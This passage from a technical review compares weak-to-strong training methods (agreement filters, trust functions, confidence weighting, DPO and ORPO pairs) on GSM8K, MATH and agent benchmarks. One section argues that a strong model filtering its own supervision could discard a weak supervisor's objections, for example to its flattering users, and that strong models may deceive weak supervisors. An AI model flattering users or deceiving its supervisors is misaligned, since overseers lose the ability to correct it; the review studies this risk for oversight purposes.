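Some of these gains look much larger when converted to PGR. Llama 3's gain of 83 questions on GSM8K raised its PGR by 113 percentage points. Deepseek gained 139 questions on the same test, but its PGR rose by only 39 points, from 51% to 90%, because its gap between weak accuracy and strong ceiling was about five times as wide.

The PGRs above 100% reflect small leads in accuracy over the strong ceiling, the score reached with perfect supervision. Llama 3 passed its ceiling by 15 questions on GSM8K and 10 on MATH, and Deepseek passed its ceiling by 11 on MATH. When Shi and colleagues tested the same Deepseek model on a larger MATH set of about 5,000 problems, its PGR fell from 127% to 107%, and its lead over the ceiling fell from 2.2 percentage points to 0.8.

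The strong ceiling also depends on which gold solutions the model trains on. Yang and colleagues suggest that models learn more easily from solutions written in a style close to their own, which would make gold solutions harder to learn from even though they are all correct.

PGR can mislead at the lower end too. Its zero point is the weak supervisor's accuracy, so if the strong model was already better than its supervisor, PGR includes ability the model had before training. On GSM8K with Gemma-2b as the supervisor, Llama2-70b has a PGR of about 67% from prompting alone.

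### A partial replication with GPT-3.5-Turbo

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, repeated part of the GSM8K experiment with a different strong model, GPT-3.5-Turbo. Their weak supervisors were Llama, Mistral and Gemma models that they had fine-tuned on Yang and colleagues' gold data. They compared three training sets:

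- the weak supervisors' own solutions
- new solutions that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote with weak solutions as examples in its prompt
- solutions written by GPT-4o, a stronger model

GPT-4o also marked the test, and a response had to match the answer key in both its reasoning and its final answer.

Training directly on the weak solutions taught GPT-3.5-Turbo no mathematical reasoning. Training on its own prompted solutions worked better, but not as well as training on GPT-4o's. This agrees with what Yang and colleagues found about full weak fine-tuning, and with the value of letting the strong model rewrite the answers. (The same authors prove that, under certain assumptions, rewriting leaves an error that no amount of data removes.)

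The replication covers only that one step, without the agreement filter, vote or contrastive pairs, so it cannot confirm the gains from the full scheme. Training on GPT-4o's solutions is also not quite the same as a strong ceiling, because the solutions come from another model and may contain mistakes.

### Agents that learn from weak attempts

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied tasks that take many steps instead of written solutions. It used three simulated environments. An agent looks for a product that fits a request in WebShop, carries out simple experiments in ScienceWorld, and does household chores in AlfWorld. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, with every action and what the agent saw after it.

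The weak supervisor, Llama2-7B, was trained on expert demonstrations and then attempted each training task several times, with the environment scoring every attempt. Ye and colleagues merged the attempts at each task into a tree, in which attempts that begin with the same actions share a branch until they diverge. They then trained the stronger Llama2-13B in two ways. One used DPO on pairs of attempts that split at the same point and ended with different scores. The other used Monte Carlo tree search to find a high-scoring path through the tree, and then fine-tuned the model on that path.

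Average rewards, on a scale from 0 to 100, were:

| Model and training | WebShop | ScienceWorld | AlfWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, expert demonstrations | 47.1 | 41.2 | 44.8 |
| Llama2-13B, expert demonstrations | 51.0 | 53.6 | 51.5 |
| Llama2-13B, pairs from the tree | 53.2 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| Llama2-13B, best paths from the tree | 56.9 | 58.2 | 57.5 |
| Llama2-13B, expert demonstrations preferred over its own attempts | 58.3 | 56.9 | 59.0 |

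Training on the best paths beat fine-tuning on expert demonstrations in all three environments. Ye and colleagues report an 11.6% relative improvement on WebShop, which is 5.9 points of reward. On AlfWorld, where an attempt either succeeds or fails, 6 points is about eight of the 134 unseen test tasks. Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with five random seeds and found the improvement statistically significant. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues report such a check.

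The advantage held with larger models. Llama2-70B gained between 4.5 and 5.3 points over fine-tuning on expert demonstrations. A better supervisor also helped. On WebShop, Llama 3 8B rose from 60.8 to 63.7 with attempts by Llama2-7B, and to 65.3 with attempts by Llama2-13B. For Llama 3 8B on AlfWorld, pairs chosen at random added 0.7 points, pairs that split at the same point added 2.2, and the best paths added 6.

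These results show that a strong model can learn from a weaker one's failures when the failed attempts are labeled correctly. The environment scored the attempts in the agent study, whereas Yang and colleagues' scheme uses the strong model's own vote to decide which solution counts as the failure, and that vote can be wrong. The agent study therefore supports using weak attempts as training material, but it does not test whether a strong model can sort them correctly by itself.

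### Trials from 2026

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trains a small network to predict from the weak teacher's internal activations whether its answer is right. The network learns from gold answers on MATH, then selects the teacher answers it scores as most trustworthy on Omni-MATH, a harder dataset. The student is then trained on the selected answers by reinforcement learning and tested on the AIME, a difficult American school competition. Unlike the two-stage schemes, this method needs gold answers from a related dataset.

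The models come from the Qwen3 family, and the figures are accuracy in percent:

| Teacher and student | Teacher | Student before training | Randomly selected weak answers | Trusted weak answers | Gold answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B teaches 4B | 4.3 | 10.9 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| 1.7B teaches 8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| 4B teaches 8B | 10.9 | 18.9 | 27.2 | 27.9 | 28.7 |
| 8B teaches itself | 18.9 | 18.9 | 26.8 | 27.4 | 28.4 |

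Every student trained on trusted answers scored within about a point of the same student trained on gold answers, but randomly selected answers also produced most of the gain. With a teacher that solves barely 4% of AIME problems, the 8B student improved by 7.1 points on random weak answers and by 8.5 on gold ones. It did slightly better when it taught itself. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from the training itself, whatever the source of the answers, and selection added 0.6 to 2.4 points.

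Selection made a much larger difference on multiple-choice questions about science and everyday situations. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 model started at 73.8% accuracy. Randomly selected answers from a 1-billion-parameter teacher raised this to 74.7%, and answers on which two weak teachers agreed raised it to 76.7%. With trusted answers, the model reached 80.9%, almost matching the 81.2% it reached with gold answers.

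Uzunoğlu and colleagues report their results as "recovery", which is similar to PGR but measures gains from the untrained student's accuracy instead of the teacher's. For the 8B student with the 1.7B teacher, PGR would be about 63% before any training, when recovery is zero by definition. After training on trusted answers, recovery was 91%.

All the students in these trials are far weaker than current frontier models, and a gain for one model may not carry over to another. Yang and colleagues found that their scheme substantially improved Llama2-70b's accuracy on GSM8K, but they saw little or no benefit from training Llama 3 70B on the same dataset.

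A model's earlier training can affect how much it learns, even when its size stays the same. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) examines reinforcement learning with little data, noisy rewards, or rewards that require no gold answers. Llama3.2-3B learned little in most of these settings when training started from the base model. It learned substantially only after fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, and did best when further pre-training preceded the fine-tuning.

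## Experiments on the filter: which answers are kept and which questions are lost

A filter can let wrong answers into the training data and throw out questions the strong model needed to learn from. Yang and colleagues compared the answers that passed their agreement filter with gold answers, which they used only for this analysis. Shi and colleagues tracked how the mix of questions changed as they made their own filter stricter.

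### How often the surviving answers are right

On GSM8K, about nine in ten of the answers that passed the agreement filter were right, even when the weak supervisor got most questions wrong. Gemma-2b solves only a quarter of the test questions, but 88% of the answers on which it agreed with Llama2-70b were correct. On MATH, with Llama2-7b as the supervisor, the filter raised accuracy about tenfold and still left more than half of the answers wrong. The table gives percentages for the first round of filtering:

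| Weak supervisor and dataset | Weak test accuracy | Surviving answers that are right | Weak solutions without a faulty step | Strong model's solutions without a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b, GSM8K | 25.2 | 88.0 | 73.1 | 73.8 |
| Llama2-7b, GSM8K | 33.8 | 89.8 | 72.5 | 76.5 |
| Mistral-7b, GSM8K | 59.5 | 92.4 | 80.1 | 77.9 |
| Llama2-7b, MATH | 4.4 | 46.1 | 32.0 | 39.2 |

The reasoning was less reliable than the answers. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o read up to 1,000 solutions from each set and pass only those with no mistake in any step. On GSM8K, the pass rates were 12 to 17 percentage points below the accuracy of the final answers, so roughly one in six solutions with a right answer contained a faulty step. The agreement filter cannot detect these faulty steps because it compares only final answers.

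For the other two supervisors on MATH, Yang and colleagues report much lower label accuracy: 30% to 32% with Gemma-2b and about 25% with Mistral-7b. But those figures include questions they added at random because so few had passed the filter. Their published counts allow a rough estimate for the filter alone. Gemma-2b answered 644 of the 6,000 training questions correctly, and the two models agreed on 448. If the added questions were typical of those on which the models disagreed, about 59% of the 448 agreed answers were right. The same calculation gives about 63% for Mistral-7b. The filter did better on MATH than the reported figures suggest, though far worse than on GSM8K.

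Adding the disagreeing questions roughly halved label accuracy with Gemma-2b and cut it by more than half with Mistral-7b. Yet the test accuracy of the combined model, which trains on both models' solutions, rose from 13.2% to 14.2% with Gemma-2b and from 14.2% to 14.8% with Mistral-7b. Those gains are five and three problems out of 500, too few to show that the additions helped, but since test accuracy did not fall, label accuracy was not all that mattered.

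### A filter that knows the gold answers

Yang and colleagues also trained models on the solutions that a perfect filter would have kept, meaning all those with a correct final answer. The table shows the resulting GSM8K test accuracy, in percent, after one round:

| Weak supervisor | Who wrote the training solutions | No filter | Agreement filter | Gold filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | Weak supervisor | 29.0 | 42.9 | 46.4 |
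| Gemma-2b | Strong model | 58.6 | 59.2 | 63.9 |
| Llama2-7b | Weak supervisor | 42.4 | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| Llama2-7b | Strong model | 59.1 | 61.7 | 64.3 |
| Mistral-7b | Weak supervisor | 61.3 | 66.0 | 67.6 |
| Mistral-7b | Strong model | 62.3 | 65.4 | 66.6 |

For solutions written by the weak supervisor, the agreement filter achieved between 74% and 96% of the gold filter's gain. It helped less with the strong model's own solutions. With Gemma-2b as the supervisor, it added 0.6 points, or eight test questions, while the gold filter added more than five points.

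Lost questions probably explain much of that shortfall. A gold filter keeps every question that the strong model answered correctly. That would be over half of the questions if the model did as well on the training set as on the test. The agreement filter keeps a correct answer only if Gemma-2b also found it, and Gemma-2b is right about a quarter of the time. The agreement filter therefore discards more than half of the strong model's correct solutions.

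The two Gemma-2b rows also show how much accuracy depends on which model wrote the training solutions. After the agreement filter, both training sets cover the same questions with the same final answers, and their steps are about equally sound. But the model scored 59.2% when trained on its own solutions and 42.9% when trained on Gemma-2b's. This fits Yang and colleagues' suggestion that a model learns more easily from solutions in its own style.

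On MATH, the gap between the two filters was wider. The strong model reached 15.6% when trained on Gemma-2b's 644 correct solutions, 11.0% when trained on the 448 solutions that passed the agreement filter, and 10.0% when trained on all 6,000 solutions.

### Why agreement helps, and when it stops helping

Suppose the weak supervisor answers a question correctly with probability $p$ and the strong model with probability $s$. If their errors are independent, both are right with probability $ps$ and both are wrong with probability $(1-p)(1-s)$. Two right answers always match, and a right answer never matches a wrong one. Let $c$ be the chance that two wrong answers happen to be the same. The probability that an agreed answer is right is then

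$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agreement}) = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)(1-s)\,c}$$

For Gemma-2b and the prompted Llama2-70b on GSM8K, $p$ is about 0.25 and $s$ about 0.56. Both models are right on 14% of questions and both are wrong on 33%. If $c$ is 0.06, the filter keeps a right answer on 14% of questions and a wrong one on about 2%, so about 88% of the surviving answers are right. The value of $c$ was chosen to match what Yang and colleagues measured, so the agreement does not confirm the formula.

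The result depends heavily on $c$. At 0.2, only 68% of the agreed answers are right, and at 0.5 only 46% are. The reason is easier to see when the formula is written as odds, the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong:

$$\text{odds after agreement} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{p/(1-p)}{c}$$

The first factor is the strong model's own odds of being right. Keeping only the agreed answers improves these odds only if $c$, the rate at which two wrong answers coincide, is below the weak supervisor's odds, $p/(1-p)$. If $c$ were above that limit, the agreed answers would be less accurate than the strong model's unfiltered answers. The limit is one third for Gemma-2b and below 0.05 for Llama2-7b on MATH, which is right only 4.4% of the time.

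$c$ is low for free-form problems because they have many possible wrong answers. On a four-option multiple-choice question, two models that pick wrong options at random pick the same one a third of the time, and more often if one wrong option is tempting. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested selecting multiple-choice answers by agreement between two weak teachers. This helped their larger OLMo2 students, but Qwen3 students with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters all scored about a point lower when trained on agreed answers than on randomly selected ones.

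The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful, because a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. In an invented example, half of the questions are easy, and the weak supervisor gets 45% of them right and the strong model 90%. On the hard half, they get 5% and 22% right. The overall accuracies are still 25% and 56%, and $c$ is still 0.06.

In this example, 90% of all agreed answers are right, slightly more than before, but nearly all the correct answers come from easy questions. Only 12% of the surviving questions are hard, and four out of five of the agreed answers to them are wrong. A high average can therefore hide the filter's failure on hard questions, where supervision is most needed. If a common mistake also makes wrong answers to the hard questions match 30% of the time, overall label accuracy falls to 65%, and about 95% of the agreed answers to hard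 questions are wrong.

### What a strict filter throws out

Shi and colleagues filtered answers by the weak supervisor's vote share, so they could make the filter stricter by raising the threshold. On MATH, a higher threshold made the labels more accurate but the remaining questions easier. Their average difficulty fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on the five-level scale. Some topics also shrank, with counting and probability falling from 10.79% of the questions to 4.31%.

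The next table shows the strong model's test accuracy, in percent, after training only on the questions that passed at each threshold:

| Threshold | Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | Llama 3 70B, MATH | Deepseek 67B, GSM8K | Deepseek 67B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 75.2 | 27.2 | 62.4 | 16.8 |
| 30% | 79.4 | 27.2 | 68.7 | 21.2 |
| 40% | 79.5 | 29.8 | 71.0 | 19.6 |
| 50% | 79.0 | 30.0 | 69.7 | 17.6 |
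| 60% | 80.1 | 31.4 | 70.4 | 15.8 |
| 70% | 80.3 | 34.4 | 71.1 | 16.4 |
| 80% | 80.1 | 33.2 | 69.1 | 15.0 |
| 90% | 80.1 | 32.6 | 68.4 | 12.0 |
| 100% | 78.2 | 22.6 | 67.6 | Not reported |

On GSM8K, every threshold beat no filter and the exact choice mattered little, but on MATH the choice mattered a great deal. Llama 3 gained seven points at a threshold of 70%, but at 100%, where all ten of the supervisor's samples had to agree, it scored below the weak supervisor's 23.8%. Deepseek did best with the loosest threshold, and at 60% or higher it did worse than with no filter.

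Shi and colleagues attribute the decline to the missing hard questions and topics. That is plausible, but a stricter filter also leaves fewer questions, and they did not hold the size of the training set fixed. Since each run made two passes through its data, a smaller set meant fewer weight updates. To separate these causes, one would have to compare the strict set with a random sample of the same size.

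In Shi and colleagues' second stage, the fine-tuned model answers the discarded questions again. They report that this brought the mix of difficulties and topics close to the original. On GSM8K with Llama 3, all 16 combinations of thresholds improved on the first stage, some by only one question. When the researchers returned all the new answers without filtering them, accuracy fell in three of four cases and stayed the same in the fourth.

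The results on MATH were less consistent. For Llama 3, 11 of the 15 combinations scored lower after the discarded questions were returned, although the best one improved slightly. A model that solves only a third of such problems will often be confidently wrong on the hardest of them, so the harm from wrong labels can outweigh the benefit of more varied questions. For Deepseek, 8 of 13 combinations improved, including all four that started from the 50% threshold, so re-answering may help most when the first filter has removed too much.

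### Reading the weak teacher's internal state

The trust functions of Uzunoğlu and colleagues use the weak teacher's internal activations, whereas a vote or a match between final answers uses only what the models write. A small network takes as input the activations from the teacher's last layer at the last token of the answer. In a test on chess puzzles, the network ranked a right answer above a wrong one 96% of the time, compared with 74% when it used the last token of the question and 50% for guessing.

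The network's selections were often very accurate. On chess puzzles, 93% to 95% of the selected moves matched the official solution. With a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model as the teacher, 95% of the selected answers to MATH training problems were right, although the teacher's test accuracy on MATH was 44%. On the harder Omni-MATH, 68% to 73% of the selected answers were right, depending on the teacher.

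For multiple-choice questions, an average of 98% of the selected answers were right with a Qwen3 teacher, but that figure is probably too high. The network was trained on MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions whose large auxiliary training set includes questions from three of the five target datasets (OpenBookQA, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge). It may therefore have seen the gold answers to some of the questions it later judged. The other two datasets, SciQ and SocialIQA, are a fairer test. With the Qwen3 teacher, 98% of the selected answers were right on SciQ and 91% on SocialIQA. With an OLMo2 teacher, the figures were 92% and 76%.

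Trust functions lose hard questions too. When the smallest Qwen3 teacher labelled Omni-MATH, the network selected 416 answers:

| Difficulty | Questions available | Answers selected | Selected answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to under 3 | 678 | 345 | 76% |
| 3 to under 4 | 224 | 20 | 65% |
| 4 to under 6 | 1,847 | 51 | 20% |

The hardest group made up two thirds of the available questions but only an eighth of the selected answers, and four fifths of those answers were wrong. A better signal did not solve the problem, because the teacher could barely answer hard questions, which left few right answers for any selector to find.

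Easier questions seem to help small students but hurt large ones. On chess, Uzunoğlu and colleagues drew random puzzles with the same mix of difficulty as the trust function's selection, without making the labels any more accurate. Compared with an ordinary random sample, this easier mix raised the accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter student from 22.1% to 24.8%, close to the 25.4% it reached with the trust function, but lowered the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter student from 38.1% to 35.9%.

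The researchers also corrected the chess labels that the trust function had got wrong, about 5% of the total, and retrained. The 14-billion-parameter student scored 43.6% with the corrections and 44.1% without them. Some of the "wrong" moves were good alternatives, and the chess engine Stockfish often rated them above the official solution. The student scored only 39.9% when trained on gold labels for randomly chosen puzzles, so the choice of puzzles mattered more here than the remaining label errors.

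In mathematics, selection mattered much more for Llama than for Qwen3. Earlier research found that Qwen models can gain from rewards that have little to do with correctness, so Uzunoğlu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B as the student and the small Gemma 3 model as the teacher. The student scored 45.8% on MATH before training. Training on random weak answers lowered this to 43.0%, and training on the answers to which the teacher gave the highest probability was even worse, at 41.3%. Training on trusted answers raised the score to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% reached with gold answers.

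The gold answers that train the network must come from a task similar to the target task. A network trained on one multiple-choice dataset worked well on other multiple-choice datasets, but one trained on chess ranked right multiple-choice answers above wrong ones only 56% of the time. In the multiple-choice and mathematics experiments, the researchers also used gold answers to the target questions to decide how many answers to keep, though not which ones.

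A small set of gold answers can set the threshold instead. Suppose $n$ checked answers pass a given threshold and a fraction $\hat r$ of them are wrong. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true error rate above that threshold is at most

$$\hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Uzunoğlu and colleagues checked 3,000 chess puzzles, set $\delta$ to 0.1, and looked for the loosest threshold that kept this bound below 10%. About 470 of the checked puzzles passed it. With that many puzzles, the square root is about 0.05, so at most about 5% of them could be wrong if the bound was to stay below 10%. The threshold kept 16% of the unchecked puzzles, with an error rate below 10%. The guarantee strictly holds only for a threshold fixed in advance. After the researchers corrected for the many thresholds they had tried, none met the target.

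### Asking the strong model what it knows

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) let the strong model replace the supervisor's label when it can probably answer the question correctly. They have the strong model answer questions from ARC, a set of science questions with gold answers, and note which ones it gets right. They then train the model to predict this for new questions. In one example, the model predicts a 13% chance that it will correctly judge whether "acid snow" is what forms when nitrogen and sulfur oxides dissolve in rain.

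If the predicted chance is above 80%, the model trains on its own label. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions:

$$\text{new label} = 0.9 \times \text{weak label} + 0.1 \times \text{weighted average of labels in the batch}$$

The average gives more weight to questions whose internal representations are more similar. If the weak supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the average is 0.9, the new label is 0.36.

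Lang and colleagues used a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters to supervise one with 14 billion on three yes-or-no tasks. Compared with full weak fine-tuning, accuracy rose from 88.1% to 90.6% on SciQ and, on two reading comprehension datasets, from 80.9% to 83.4% (BoolQ) and from 81.4% to 83.9% (CosmosQA).

Much of this gain came from the extra gold-labelled training rather than from choosing labels. In a control run, the model learned from the gold-labelled ARC questions to predict what it knew, but still trained on every weak label. It scored 90.0% on SciQ, 82.6% on BoolQ and 82.3% on CosmosQA. The extra training therefore accounts for about three quarters of the gain on SciQ, two thirds on BoolQ and a third on CosmosQA.

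The model's ability to predict which questions it could answer also did not transfer to mathematics. After training on ARC, it gave a higher score to a question it could answer than to one it could not 89% of the time on SciQ and about 80% of the time on the two reading tasks. On GSM8K this fell to 48%, slightly worse than guessing, so using the score to select mathematics answers would be almost random. Even after training on GSM8K itself, the model reached only 69%.

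### Weighting instead of discarding

A cutoff treats an answer just above it as fully reliable and one just below it as worthless. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, keep every example but give the doubtful ones less weight. Their data are pairs of chatbot replies, not mathematics. A weak model with 125 or 500 million parameters learns from a sample of human comparisons to score replies, then marks the higher-scoring reply in each new pair as preferred. If the scores differ by $d$, the pair's loss in preference optimization gets the weight

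$$C = 2\sigma(d) - 1$$

where $\sigma$ is the same logistic function as in the DPO loss. A difference of 2 gives a weight of 0.76, and a difference of 0.2 gives 0.10, so a pair that the weak model can barely separate has almost no effect.

The weak models matched the human choice in only 63% to 69% of pairs, yet Afzali and colleagues found that training on the 30% of pairs where the weak model was most confident often beat training on human labels. Weighting pairs by confidence worked better than the cutoff. Over six comparisons, the model's reply after preference training beat its reply from before 72.3% of the time with weighting and 68.5% of the time with the 30% cutoff. Weighting also removes the need to find the best cutoff, which differed between datasets, as it did for Shi and colleagues.

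Weighting with human labels for only 30% of the data also beat training on human labels for all of it in seven of eight comparisons. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because another model judged the replies and each result comes from a single run. Each trained model was also compared with its own starting point, and those starting points had been trained on different labels. People often disagree about which reply is better, so the weak model may be confident mainly on the clear cases, whereas a confident answer to a mathematics problem can be plainly wrong.

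### When the supervised model chooses its supervision

These methods differ widely in how much control the strong model has over its own training. Trust functions, Afzali and colleagues' weights and the first stage of Shi and colleagues' scheme all depend on the weak model, and the strong model has no influence on them. Under the agreement filter, either model can exclude a label. In Lang and colleagues' method, the strong model can override its weak supervisor.

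Letting the strong model decide which answers to keep makes sense if it already knows the correct ones and training only has to draw them out. It is riskier if the supervisor is trying to change what the model does. The agreement filter removes every example in which the supervisor's answer differs from the strong model's. The remaining examples can teach the model to lay out its work and answer more consistently, but none of them directly contradicts an answer it already gives. If a model tends to flatter users and its weaker supervisor objects, the filter would discard those objections, even though they are the useful part of the supervision.

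On GSM8K, researchers can check whether the supervisor or the strong model was right. On tasks that people cannot judge, a disagreement might mean that either one is mistaken, or that the strong model is pursuing something its supervisor does not want. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that strong models may deceive weak ones and that their classifier may not be robust to this. None of these experiments tested a model that had a reason to select misleading labels.

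Developers could have people examine a random sample of the labels that the strong model rejected, at least on questions that people can still judge given enough time. Checking only the accepted labels would not be enough, because they could be 90% correct even if the filter had removed every important objection.

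## Experiments on the second stage: contrastive pairs or repaired labels

After stage one, researchers can train the strong model on contrastive pairs, as Yang and colleagues do, or improve the training set and fine-tune the model again, as Shi and colleagues do. Pairs have produced large gains on school mathematics, sometimes even when both solutions came from the model being trained. But when a weak model judged the solutions, repairing the training set worked better.

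### DPO and ORPO on the same pairs

Yang and colleagues trained their combined model on its contrastive pairs in two ways: with DPO, and with ORPO, which adds a fine-tuning term on the preferred solution. Both methods helped on GSM8K, but DPO lowered accuracy on MATH with every weak supervisor. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the change from stage one in brackets:

| Dataset and weak supervisor | After stage one | After DPO | After ORPO |
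|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Gemma-2b | 56.0 | 64.5 (+8.5) | 63.9 (+7.9) |
| GSM8K, Llama2-7b | 62.6 | 66.2 (+3.6) | 68.2 (+5.5) |
| GSM8K, Mistral-7b | 68.4 | 71.0 (+2.6) | 72.2 (+3.8) |
| MATH, Llama2-7b | 14.0 | 12.0 (−2.0) | 15.0 (+1.0) |
| MATH, Gemma-2b | 14.2 | 11.6 (−2.6) | 16.0 (+1.8) |
| MATH, Mistral-7b | 14.8 | 13.4 (−1.4) | 17.0 (+2.2) |

The individual changes on MATH could be due to chance, but the gap between the two methods is more convincing because ORPO solved 15 to 22 more problems than DPO with each of the three supervisors.

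Yang and colleagues attribute DPO's losses to a lack of regularization, which earlier researchers had blamed for similar declines on MATH. ORPO's fine-tuning term provides some regularization, but the comparison does not isolate its effect, because Yang and colleagues also used a higher learning rate for ORPO and tried three settings of its weight.

### Pairs made only from the model's own samples

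All of these pairs include the weak supervisor's solution. To test whether that matters, Yang and colleagues built GSM8K pairs in which both solutions came from the combined model, with Llama2-7b as the weak supervisor in stage one. DPO on these pairs gave accuracy of 62.40%, 0.22 points (three questions) below the starting model. With the weak solutions included, DPO had solved 50 more questions.

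Yang and colleagues' explanation is that the model already ranks the two answers in a self-made pair in the intended order.

This is true of final answers but not always of written solutions. Suppose a model has six solutions to the clip question that end in 72, each with a probability of 10%, and one that ends in 24, with a probability of 20%. The answer 72 gets about 60% of the votes, yet the most probable single solution ends in 24. A pair in which a solution ending in 72 is preferred over the one ending in 24 would reverse the model's ranking. Training on that pair could therefore raise accuracy under greedy decoding, which writes only one solution per question. The experiment was also narrow, with one weak supervisor and only DPO.

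### Large gains from self-made pairs

In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that self-made pairs can work very well. They trained the base version of Llama 3 8B on pairs of its own solutions, without a weak supervisor, and its GSM8K accuracy rose by 22.7 points in two rounds.

In each round, the model writes eight solutions to every question. If the most frequent answer gets at least half the votes, a solution that reaches it becomes the preferred half of the pair. The rejected half is a solution with the least frequent answer. To find more of these, the researchers draw eight further samples at a higher temperature. Each pair then gets a weight:

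$$w = \frac{\text{votes for the preferred answer} - \text{votes for the rejected answer}}{\text{all votes}}$$

The weight is 0.75 if the preferred answer gets seven of the eight votes and the rejected one gets one, and 0.125 if they get four and three. The weight multiplies the whole loss, which is the DPO loss plus a fine-tuning term on the preferred solution.

The trained model then samples new solutions for a second round, which starts from that model's weights. Training makes the votes more one-sided, so Prasad and colleagues raise the threshold to 70% on GSM8K and 60% on MATH. They also use problems that another version of Llama 3 wrote by imitating examples, adding them in both rounds on MATH but only in the second on GSM8K.

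The table compares the method with alternatives. The figures are accuracy in percent with greedy decoding:

| Training | GSM8K, round 1 | GSM8K, round 2 | MATH, round 1 | MATH, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on majority answers | 53.5 | 56.7 | 16.8 | 17.0 |
| Pairs marked by a separate reward model | 48.7 | 50.1 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| Pairs marked by the vote, equal weights | 58.5 | 62.6 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
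| Pairs marked by the vote, weighted | 61.0 | 63.9 | 17.4 | 19.7 |
| Pairs marked by gold answers | 61.4 | 64.3 | 18.6 | 20.3 |

Before training, the model scored 41.2% on GSM8K and 14.5% on MATH. After two rounds of training on weighted self-made pairs, it scored within a point of what it reached with pairs marked by gold answers on both datasets. The pattern was similar with Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 43.1% to 64.2% on GSM8K and from 15.7% to 23.2% on MATH.

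As with the filters in stage one, a stricter threshold gave better labels but fewer pairs to train on. In the first round on MATH, a threshold of 10% left 6,700 pairs, and training on them gave an accuracy of 15.4%. At 50%, 1,800 pairs remained and accuracy was 17.4%. At 70%, fewer than 700 pairs remained and accuracy was 14.8%, barely above the untrained model's.

Prasad and colleagues also tested an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B model on ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles. It solved 11.6% of the puzzles before training and 18.1% after two rounds, slightly more than the 17.2% solved by the 70-billion-parameter version. Fine-tuning on majority answers alone reached 16.8%, so the weighted pairs helped it solve only 13 more puzzles. The model also trained on the test puzzles, though without their solutions.

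### Why the results conflict

Yang and colleagues' model had much less left to learn than Prasad and colleagues' model. Prasad and colleagues started from a base model that solved 41.2% of GSM8K, and fine-tuning it on majority answers produced about two thirds of the total gain. Yang and colleagues' combined model had already been fine-tuned twice and solved 62.6%. It had received comparable training before it was trained on any self-made pairs.

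The gain from adding rejected solutions is a fairer comparison with Yang and colleagues' loss of 0.22 points. Pairs with equal weights beat fine-tuning on majority answers by 5.9 points on GSM8K and 1.8 on MATH after two rounds. Weighting cannot explain this part of the conflict, because these pairs were weighted equally. The extra problems cannot fully explain it either, because pairs already led by 5 points in the first GSM8K round, which used no extra problems.

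The fine-tuning term may explain some of the difference. Yang and colleagues tested self-made pairs only with plain DPO, and their MATH results suggest that such a term can matter. Training length may also contribute, since Prasad and colleagues made ten passes through the pairs and Yang and colleagues made one.

Prasad and colleagues also used about 800 questions with gold answers to choose the best of the ten passes and to set the threshold. The model never trained on those answers, but the researchers could use them to discard a pass that had done harm. A developer without gold answers would not have that check.

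More recent work shows that plain DPO can succeed with self-made pairs. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, had three copies of a model answer a question, read each other's solutions and answer again. Solutions that reached the majority answer became the preferred halves of pairs, and the rest became the rejected halves. The table shows the accuracy of a single copy, in percent, before training, after fine-tuning on the majority solutions and after DPO:

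| Model | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, fine-tuning | GSM8K, DPO | MATH, before | MATH, fine-tuning | MATH, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2B | 23.0 | 24.8 | 43.9 | 7.7 | 11.5 | 23.5 |
| Llama 3B | 57.3 | 56.0 | 65.0 | 27.9 | 25.9 | 40.7 |
| Phi 4B | 67.3 | 69.6 | 76.9 | 34.6 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| Llama 8B | 57.9 | 42.1 | 77.4 | 22.9 | 23.2 | 46.0 |

DPO improved every model on GSM8K and three of the four on MATH, so self-made pairs do not always need a fine-tuning term. These models had already learned to follow instructions, which may be why fine-tuning on majority solutions helped them so little. But their attempts often disagreed, partly because Samanta and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0 and cut solutions off at 256 tokens. Some of DPO's gain may come from learning to work under those conditions, although they report that improvements persisted without the token limit.

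Self-made pairs therefore seem most useful when a model's individual attempts are much less accurate than its majority answers. Before training, Prasad and colleagues' model was right on 41.2% of GSM8K questions with one greedy solution and on at least 51.8% with a majority vote. If Yang and colleagues' combined model had a much smaller gap, it would have learned little from its own pairs.

### When a weak model judges the pairs

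In all these experiments, the trained model marks the pairs by its own majority vote. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt used a weak model to mark them instead. They fine-tuned a small model on gold solutions, then trained the strong model on solutions the small model wrote. To mark the pairs, they used a second copy of the small model, which they had trained to pick the gold solution over one written by a half-trained version of the small model.

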